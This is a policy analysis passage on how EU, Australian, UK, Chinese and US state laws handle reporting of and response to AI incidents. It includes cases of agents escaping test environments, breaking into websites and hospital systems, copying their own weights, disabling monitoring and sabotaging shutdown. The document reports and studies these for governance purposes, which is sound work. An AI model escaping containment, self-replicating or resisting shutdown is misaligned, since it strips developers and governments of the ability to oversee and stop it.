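The Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" allows. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines. It is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary tool that developers can use to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
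| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, what the developer is doing and what it recommends the authorities do. A root cause analysis can come later. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

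In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If the agent had entered a European portal and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August under these deadlines, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.

The Code expressly mentions a model copying its own weights, under the term "(self-)exfiltration", which it defines as the model itself or an unauthorised actor accessing the weights or transferring them from secure storage. The Code also lists loss of control among the four systemic risks that every signatory must assess.

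However, under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail if there is a conflict, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). If a model copied its weights to a rented server and did nothing else, its developer could argue that no serious incident had occurred. The Commission could reply that losing the weights is serious harm to the developer's property, and that the five-day deadline would have little purpose if such breaches didn't count. The Code also contains an instruction to interpret it in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours the Commission. But developers might reasonably wait for a clearer answer before reporting an embarrassing incident.

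### The first reports and the research exemption

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of the summer's break-ins before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems stored results and left hints for later agents on DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Some also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when.

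OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv, which obtained confirmation from the Commission, notes in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before developers have to report it.

Developers may also have a more basic defence in Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing, and lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing outside the Act, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) similarly questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

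The exemption ends when the model goes on the market, so it shouldn't protect a developer that is testing a version it has already released. It also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an agent on Hugging Face's live servers was operating in such conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to go there. The Code expects signatories to manage risks during development too, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law.

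Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents may not be. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Act's reporting duty would be weakest for unreleased models, which are often the most capable.

### What the Commission can do about a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use three powers against the developer of a general-purpose model.

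Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to help.

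Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask the developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for a systemic risk to be reduced only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat that condition, so the Commission could arguably request these without an evaluation if it had strong evidence from elsewhere.

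Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data backup software company, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

#### How fast the powers work

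None of the three articles sets a deadline for the Commission. It issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, 27 days after its powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

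In mid-October the Commission was still gathering information about the summer's break-ins. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Constantin, the Commission's questions cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This pace is sensible for investigating past incidents but far too slow for stopping an agent.

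In an emergency, the Commission could request a model's withdrawal within days if it already had the evidence. EU product law normally gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure, but it allows an exception for urgent cases. The AI Act extends this procedure to developers of general-purpose models. The Commission would still depend on the developer to carry out the withdrawal, because the AI Office has no staff on the developer's premises and no control over its servers.

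The more serious limit is geographical. Withdrawing a model stops the developer from supplying it in the EU, and recalling it disables the copies that customers there already use. Neither measure clearly covers a model still being trained or tested in California, so a developer could comply fully with a withdrawal while the agent that caused the incident kept running.

### The crisis bodies

The EU's crisis bodies deal with an incident's effects and cannot order a developer to do anything. National governments remain responsible for managing emergencies on their own territory, and the EU helps them coordinate.

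| Mechanism | What it does | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| EU-CyCLONe | Brings together national authorities that manage large cyber crises | The national authorities |
| Civil Protection Mechanism | Sends equipment, experts and supplies to a country that cannot cope | The affected country, by asking for help |
| Integrated political crisis response (IPCR) | Coordinates decisions among governments and EU institutions | The country holding the Council presidency |

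EU-CyCLONe was created to link the technicians who handle a cyber incident with the politicians who decide how to respond. It works under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services offered through computer systems. An incident is large-scale if it causes more disruption than one country can handle or significantly affects at least two.

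NIS2 also requires companies in important sectors to report significant incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of one, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must indicate whether the company suspects a malicious or unlawful act, but the company must report the incident either way. Similarly, Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* finds that privacy law requires a victim to report a personal data breach whether or not a human carried out the attack.

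In June 2025 the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, adopted a blueprint for managing cyber crises. It describes how technical teams, EU-CyCLONe and political leaders should work together. The blueprint is a recommendation, so it gives nobody new powers, and it is written for crises that start with a cyber incident.

The Civil Protection Mechanism covers any situation, cyber or otherwise, that has or may have a severe impact on people, property or the environment. Its Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Brussels is open day and night. If an AI agent caused a long blackout, the centre could arrange for other countries to send generators, but it couldn't help to contain the agent.

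The IPCR is the broadest of these mechanisms. It covers crises whose impact or political significance is so great that they need coordination at EU political level. The presidency can activate it on its own initiative or at a member state's request, and then invites the affected countries and EU institutions to a round table. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Croatian presidency activated the information-sharing mode on 28 January 2020 and moved to full activation on 2 March.

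### Would an AI Office report reach them?

NIS2 requires national cyber authorities to inform other affected countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of a significant incident where appropriate, especially if it concerns two or more countries. Article 73 of the AI Act requires national regulators to inform the Commission of incidents involving high-risk systems. But neither the AI Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to forward a developer's report to EU-CyCLONe, the coordination centre or the Council presidency.

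Such a rule is arguably unnecessary. The AI Office belongs to the Commission department that also handles cybersecurity policy, and the coordination centre is in another part of the Commission. The Commission already takes part in EU-CyCLONe and helps to write the situation reports for the IPCR. An official who recognised an emergency could alert all of them with a few phone calls. The Act's confidentiality rules shouldn't prevent this, because they allow authorities to exchange information and issue warnings.

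The Australian case is a good reason to want a rule anyway. Services Australia could also have called the national coordinator at any time, but it classified the breach as a low-impact vulnerability and waited. AI Office staff could make the same mistake, since their job is to decide whether a company has broken the law. The texts don't say who at the office would decide that a report also needs a crisis response. The decision would probably go to the head of the AI Office or to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, and getting it could take time over a weekend.

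### The escape case, step by step

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an agent leaves a US developer's test environment and enters the servers of a Belgian cloud company. It disrupts appointment systems at hospitals in Belgium and France. The developer has signed the Code, and its model is already on sale in the EU, so the research exemption doesn't apply.

| Date | Step | Rule or discretion? |
|---|---|---|
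| 2 March | The cloud company sends an early warning to Belgium's cyber authority | Rule: NIS2, within 24 hours |
| 2–3 March | Belgium informs France and ENISA | Rule, with some judgement: NIS2 requires this "where appropriate" |
| 4 March | The cloud company sends its fuller notification | Rule: NIS2, within 72 hours |
| 4 March | The developer realises that its own agent is responsible | Neither: it depends on the developer's monitoring |
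| 9 March | The developer reports to the AI Office | Rule for the report (Article 55); the five-day limit comes from the voluntary Code |
| 9 March | The AI Office alerts EU-CyCLONe | Discretion |
| 10 March | EU-CyCLONe's members assess the incident and brief their governments | Discretion over timing; NIS2 gives them the task |
| 11 March | Lithuania, which holds the Council presidency, activates the IPCR | Discretion |
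| 12 March | Ministers meet in the Council | Discretion |
| 23 March | The Commission asks the developer to withdraw the model | Discretion; the developer normally has 10 working days to respond first |

The dates from 10 to 12 March are optimistic guesses, because no rule sets them. The withdrawal date assumes that the Commission gives the developer notice on 9 March and doesn't use the exception for urgent cases.

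The two-day deadline for critical infrastructure, which would fall on 6 March, would apply only if the disruption were both serious and irreversible. If the hospitals could restore their appointment systems from a backup, the developer might reasonably use the five-day limit.

The Council could also meet much earlier. Belgium could raise the alarm on 2 March, and Lithuania could activate the IPCR the same day without hearing from the AI Office. But ministers would then be discussing an attack by an unknown intruder, and might spend their time asking which foreign government was responsible instead of calling a company in California, as they needed to. A rule requiring the AI Office to alert EU-CyCLONe within hours would help most in this case.

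Even with all the facts, ministers could not order the developer to stop its agent. Belgium could help the cloud company block the agent, and the Commission could threaten the developer with a fine. If the developer had lost control of the model or refused to shut it down, the EU would have to ask the US government to act.

### The permissions, in-house and copies cases

An agent that deletes a hospital's records with valid credentials causes an incident under NIS2, because the directive's definition doesn't depend on whether the agent had lawful authority. Unwanted payments that a bank's systems processed correctly may fall outside NIS2, as they may under the US definitions. Under the AI Act, a large enough loss might count as serious harm to property, but the definition doesn't specify whether this includes money. The developer also might not know about the payments, because they happened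 in a customer's accounts. The Code's intended remedy is for developers to make it easier for customers and other companies to report incidents to them.

The in-house case lacks the causal link to harm. Suppose a model disables its own monitoring and engineers restore it an hour later. This is a malfunction, but it isn't a serious incident under Article 3(49) because nobody has died, no infrastructure has failed, and no one has lost property or had their rights infringed. Under the Code it would be a near miss, which developers need to mention only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. The result might differ if the model also accessed its own weights in secure storage, since the Code's definition of exfiltration covers access as well as copying.

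The AI Office could still find out from an employee. It runs an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with developers of general-purpose models, and it can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. It could then use Article 91 to demand the developer's records, although the developer might again rely on the research exemption.

In the copies case, the developer should report the copying within five days if the Code's wording prevails. The Commission's powers over the developer are of little use after that, because the copies run on other companies' servers. NIS2 may not help either if the copies pay their bills and leave their hosts' systems intact. The IPCR fits best because it doesn't require a cyber incident, a product or proof of harm. The presidency could bring together the countries where the copies were running, but each government would have to use its own laws to get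 the servers switched off.

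## Australia, the United Kingdom and China

Australia, the United Kingdom and China each have a general system for deciding who leads the response to an emergency. Australia has a default lead for hazards that nobody planned for, while the UK expects the department that normally handles a subject to take charge. China's national emergency plan mentions AI security, but the lead still seems to depend on how officials classify the event.

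| Country | Governing documents | Default lead | Place of AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Government Crisis Management Framework | National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA), if no existing plan fits | Not on the hazard list | Officials may use the cyber plan and never reach the default |
| United Kingdom | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and Cabinet Office guidance | The department responsible for the subject | Treated mainly as a long-term risk | No department publicly named for loss of control |
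| China | Emergency Response Law and National Emergency Response Plan | Depends on the type and severity of the event | On a list of areas to monitor | No clear lead for AI, and little practical guidance on loss of control |

### Australia's hazard list

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024) assigns each listed hazard a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official within that agency. Leading the response gives ministers and officials no legal powers beyond those they already have.

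Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists 13 specific hazards, from plant diseases to space weather, and AI isn't among them. A final entry covers any "novel or ambiguous hazard" that existing plans can't deal with. For such a hazard, the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA), which normally handles bushfires, floods and storms, coordinates the response until officials agree on a more suitable agency.

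On paper, Australia always has a lead agency. The prime minister's department can choose the first coordinating agency and replace it later. In the highest of the framework's four tiers, which covers extreme to catastrophic crises, NEMA takes over and the prime minister becomes the lead minister.

#### The argument for an AI crisis plan

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler work for Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns on major risks. They argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that AI incidents don't match any listed hazard. The nearest is a cyber incident, for which the Department of Home Affairs coordinates the response. But a model that coaches someone to make a biological weapon doesn't breach the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. They add that when a model evades its operator and copies itself, the harm comes from its own behaviour and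 not from a compromised system.

The biological weapon example is convincing, although the framework's plans for terrorism and public health would cover much of the damage. The self-copying example is weaker because the framework defines a cyber incident as an "unwanted or unexpected" event that could affect a system or its information. This definition doesn't require an attacker or a lack of lawful authority, so it covers an agent that escapes, deletes records or copies secret weights. The definition fits poorly only once the agent's copies are renting servers and using them normally.

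Grundy and Sadler are more persuasive when they warn that choosing the cyber plan would bring in the wrong people and the wrong procedures. In the Medicare case, for example, Services Australia didn't involve the AI Safety Institute at first. A broad definition of a cyber incident makes this more likely, because it gives officials little reason to look for another plan. NEMA's default role applies only when no existing plan is suitable.

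The proposed dedicated plan would introduce AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts to the emergency system before a crisis. It would also settle in advance who can authorise steps such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or asking a computing provider to act. Because many of the models and companies are overseas, the plan would need working contacts abroad, especially in the United States.

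#### Who could give orders in Australia

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives the government some power to enforce its decisions. If an incident is harming critical infrastructure and seriously threatens Australia's stability, defence or security, a minister can authorise directions to companies. The government can give these directions only when no other regulatory system would work and the company is unwilling or unable to fix the problem. The act covers several sectors, including data storage and processing. Since December 2024, the power to give directions has not been limited to cyber incidents.

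Home Affairs could therefore direct an Australian data centre to switch off copies of a model that were attacking the electricity grid. It would have more trouble with copies that hadn't yet threatened any infrastructure, and it couldn't effectively use the act against a developer's servers in California. Grundy and Sadler want the government to review whether the act properly covers providers of high-end AI computing.

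Australia's AI Safety Institute can't lead the response to a loss-of-control incident. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes it as an advisory body with A$30 million in funding and no statutory powers. The government also created an Office of AI in July 2026, but its job is to oversee the design of national AI standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*.

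#### What changed after the Medicare breach

The framework does not appear to have changed since the breach. The latest known edition, from September 2025, contains only minor administrative updates, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

The Australian government's rapid review of the breach could still lead to changes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese published and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November 2026 but did not release the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that agencies responsible for national crisis plans should consider how AI could affect the hazards in those plans and propose changes by the end of the year.

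This would help the energy department prepare for a blackout caused by an AI agent, for example. But each agency would start from a hazard it already manages, so the exercise could leave loss of control without a plan of its own.

Albanese also promised an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. It could give the lead agency better information and possibly legal powers over developers. But it wouldn't necessarily lead the response, just as Australia's energy regulators don't coordinate the response to every blackout.

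### The UK's lead department model

In the UK, local police, councils and other responders handle most emergencies. When central government has to get involved, the department normally responsible for the subject usually becomes the lead government department. For example, the health department leads on pandemics and the environment department on flooding. The Cabinet Office published its current crisis management guidance, the Amber Book, in 2025.

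This approach puts people who know the subject in charge, but loss of control could fall to several parts of government:

- The Cabinet Office maintains the crisis system and runs the emergency meetings, known as COBR, where ministers make decisions. It also settles which department leads if this is unclear.
- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology makes AI policy, so it is the obvious candidate if a model malfunctions and there is no attacker.
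- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, coordinates the technical response to serious cyberattacks.
- The AI Security Institute, part of the technology department, tests models and advises the government, but it isn't a regulator. Its change of name from "safety" to "security" reflects a focus on larger-scale risks, including cybersecurity, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

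No published UK document appears to name a lead agency for a loss-of-control incident. The 2023 National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies that the UK prepares for, treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that does its damage gradually, unlike a flood or an explosion. That classification makes sense for job losses or misinformation, but it doesn't establish which agency a duty officer should call if an AI agent escapes human control.

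For cyber incidents in the most serious category on the NCSC's scale, ministers and the Cabinet Office give strategic direction while the NCSC coordinates across government. The scale describes that category as a cyberattack, so officials would probably apply it to an AI agent that broke into hospitals, whatever its motive, but might not apply it to one that misused access its operator had granted.

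The director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has warned of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that may evade human control, according to the House of Lords Library. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a breach like the Medicare one was likely, "if not inevitable", in Britain. He also said that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, would lead a government programme, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026). This doesn't mean Jarvis would lead an emergency response, but the choice of him suggests that the technology department wouldn't automatically be in charge of one.

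The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, has worked on this problem more than most. In September 2025 it examined how prepared the UK was for AI-related security incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure or misuse by malicious actors (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). In February 2026 it published *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*. The Longterm Wiki lists government coordination in response to AI incidents among the Centre's current interests.

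#### What UK ministers could order

Narayan asked AI companies not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks. Ministers don't appear to have an AI-specific power to stop a release, and no bill before Parliament seems designed to give them one.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let the government direct regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangers national security. It would not cover companies simply for developing AI, and the government might not be able to use the power against copies of a model that did not damage their host's systems.

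Ministers have a much broader power under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. The Act's definition of an emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting health services, communications or the supply of energy or money. The event doesn't have to involve an attacker, a foreign threat or a breach of a computer system. Emergency regulations can prohibit specified activities and requisition property, so they could probably require a cloud company in London to switch off particular servers.

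The government must show that the emergency is happening or about to happen, that the measures are urgently needed and that existing law may not be enough. Regulations normally lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of receiving them. No government used this power in the act's first 20 years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ministers might hesitate to use it against a model that hadn't yet hurt anyone, and they would need another government's help if the model was running abroad.

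UK ministers have broader powers than a US president would have in a purely domestic AI incident, where the president's best option may be an untested reading of the Defense Production Act. The UK's main problem is therefore working out who would advise ministers to use their powers.

### China's emergency plan

China has gone further than Australia or the UK in mentioning AI in its emergency documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas requiring "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

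Grundy and Sadler describe China as the only country with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. That overstates the case if they mean a plan specifically for AI, because putting AI on a list of dangers to monitor does not establish who should respond to an AI incident.

The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
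3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

Chinese law sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. Local governments normally respond first, and the State Council, China's cabinet, directs the response to the most serious cases. An AI system that malfunctioned could count as an accident, while one that spread panic or attacked the government might be a public security incident. Different ministries handle these two categories, so officials would have to classify the event before they could be sure who was in charge.

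#### Which body would probably lead

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would most likely lead China's response. It regulates generative AI and coordinates the response to major cyber incidents. China's 2017 cyber incident plan explicitly covers harm caused by software defects and faults, so the CAC could act without first finding an attacker. It would have a weaker claim to lead if a model manipulated a financial market or helped someone release a pathogen, because other agencies already manage those problems.

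Whichever agency led China's response would have strong legal powers. The Emergency Response Law allows a government dealing with a disaster or accident to prohibit the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. These powers would presumably cover data centres. The government could also give orders directly to Chinese developers, whereas Australia and the UK would often be dealing with a company based in the United States.

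#### TC260's guidance

The most detailed AI guidance comes from TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Its guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI services, issued in September 2025, define four levels of severity and ten categories of incident. They cover problems including AI-generated cyberattacks, backdoors and tampering with models, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They also adapt the four phases of the Emergency Response Law for companies.

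This is useful advice for a company preparing its own response. But TC260 writes standards and does not command emergency responses. A company could correctly grade an incident at the highest level and still not know which ministry would take over.

Chinese guidance mentions loss of control but gives less practical help with it. TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework lists loss of human control as a risk and made preventing it a principle in 2025. But Zhang and colleagues find that current measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophic risks. For example, the mandatory assessments before release check whether a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reliable. These assessments apply to public-facing services that could influence public opinion, so they may not cover a model that its developer uses only in-house.

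Some organisations in China have voluntarily gone further. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with warning thresholds for loss of control. Crossing its "red lines" can lead to limits on a model's development or release. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves, but did not publish the results.

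Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require developers of the most advanced models to adopt similar policies, with tests for dangerous capabilities and agreed safeguards at each threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, which stop fires from starting, and say they are less interested in fire escapes. The proposal would strengthen the first two phases of China's system but would not determine which agency leads the third.

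### Whether listing AI settles who leads

China lists AI security but doesn't clearly assign it to any agency. Australia doesn't list AI, but it has a lead agency for hazards that no plan covers. Australia's default rule therefore does more to establish who would lead the response than China's mention of AI. Listing a hazard establishes who leads only if the entry also names an agency, as Australia's entries for other hazards do.

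Assuming no human attacker, the four cases would probably go to the following bodies.

| Case | Australia | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape case | Home Affairs | NCSC, with the Cabinet Office and ministers if the harm is severe | CAC |
| Permissions case | Home Affairs for deleted records; unclear for payments | NCSC or the technology department for deleted records; the Treasury if payments threaten banks | CAC for deleted records; unclear for payments |
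| In-house case | Nobody, unless it threatens serious harm | The technology department, if the developer tells it | CAC, if it finds out |
| Copies case | Home Affairs, then NEMA if the cyber plan doesn't work | Whichever department the Cabinet Office chooses | The State Council if the threat is grave; otherwise probably CAC |

Even Australia's broad framework might not cover an AI agent's payments, because it isn't intended for financial crises that governments manage mainly through policy. The Treasury and the central bank might deal with the payments outside the framework. They would know how to stabilise the banks, but would need someone else to find and stop the agent.

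A hazard list entry for AI could also be too broad. Almost any future blackout or cyberattack might involve an AI system, and sending them all to an AI agency would take work away from people who already do it well. If the entry covered only models that their operators can't stop, the energy department could still restore power while the AI lead dealt with the model.

Such an entry would also give staff who receive a first report a reason to pass it on. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI identified one of its own models as the intruder. That would have been enough reason for whoever read the email to alert an AI lead immediately, even if the damage looked minor.

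## Laws requiring developers to shut down models or report incidents

A government can order a developer to stop an AI model only if the developer has a way to stop it, and can respond only to incidents it knows about. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to be able to shut their models down and to report safety incidents. The governor vetoed it. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to report incidents but not to have a means of shutdown. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would require a means of shutdown.

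### California's shutdown bill of 2024

Senate Bill 1047 applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the digest of the bill in CalMatters' *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of three things:

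- the training of the model;
- the model itself, where the developer controlled it;
- all derivatives of the model that the developer controlled, such as fine-tuned versions.

This definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded or stolen. Without that exclusion, publishing a model's weights would have been effectively illegal, because no developer can switch off every copy of a published model.

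When shutting down a model, the developer had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It also had to write a safety protocol describing when it would carry out a full shutdown. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models but gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The Attorney General could only sue a developer for breaking the law and ask a court for an injunction.

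Companies that ran large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. These incidents included a model acting on its own initiative or its weights escaping, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm such as mass casualties.

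Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them. He argued that it would have imposed strict rules on large models even when they did routine work. Because it exempted smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, he thought it could give the public a "false sense of security". His criticism applies less to loss of control, because that risk is a greater concern with the most capable models, which are usually expensive to train.

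### California's reporting law

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 exactly a year after the veto. It followed a state policy report that favoured standardised disclosures over prescriptive controls, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law has no shutdown requirement. Since January 2026, it has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's emergency management agency. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

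- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

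SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes loss of control as also covering major property damage, but the statute counts property damage only as part of a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, which could be a police force or a public safety agency. The law doesn't say exactly which one, so the developer has to work out whom to contact, much as OpenAI did when it emailed Services Australia.

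SB 53 is also narrower than the vetoed bill. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Medicare breach to California, because nobody is known to have been injured and the agent was looking for health statistics. Whether it had to report the Hugging Face break-in is less clear. OpenAI's agents got past its controls during a test of hacking skills that was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI itself. But the state would have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques and that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

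### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law, including its definition of a critical safety incident. The final act doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models either.

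The main difference between the New York and California laws for incident response is the reporting deadline. New York developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, compared with 15 days in California. The deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. However, the 72 hours start only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation can delay the report.

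Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that this office replaced the Attorney General as the recipient.

### What the two offices can do with a report

Neither law lets the office that receives incident reports order a developer to stop a model. Both states require a report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short and plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. These details are enough to alert an emergency official, but they don't identify which servers a responder should isolate.

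Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California's office can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The office isn't required to share the report, and if it doesn't, CISA might never learn of the incident. Similarly, the EU's AI Office could fail to alert the crisis bodies in Brussels. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report.

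But the Office of Emergency Services has experience that most AI regulators lack. It coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, and it includes California's cybersecurity centre. After proclaiming a state of emergency, the governor can commandeer private property needed for the response under state law. That might include a data centre, although no governor appears to have tried this with an AI model. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so the state could be a useful fallback if the federal government was slow to act, though it would have no authority over servers elsewhere.

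New York's office will know more about the companies. It can issue regulations, charge developers fees and require them to register, and it must publish annual reports. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, reports that the Attorney General enforces the act and that private citizens can't sue under it. The Department of Financial Services would be especially useful in the permissions case, because it could warn the banks it supervises if an AI agent were making damaging payments. If an agent were attacking hospitals, the department would have to call in another agency.

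Slides from NIST's May workshop warn governments against "assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability" and against setting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The need for a fast response conflicts with the need for thorough analysis if one report has to serve both. A better system would have developers send a short alert within hours and a full analysis later, as the EU's Code of Practice partly does.

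SB 53 also gives California some information about models that a developer uses only in-house. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries that a model was risky, but the summaries would not alert them the same day if the model disabled its monitoring.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

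Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The federal bill goes further than SB 1047 because it would let the government order a shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security would use this power through the director of CISA.

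The bill covers AI systems whose training uses computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A strict reading of the revenue test would exempt a company whose only qualifying model was new. The department could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

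Companies would have to be able to stop a model answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. They would also have to report "covered incidents" to the department within 15 days. These include:

- a system sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
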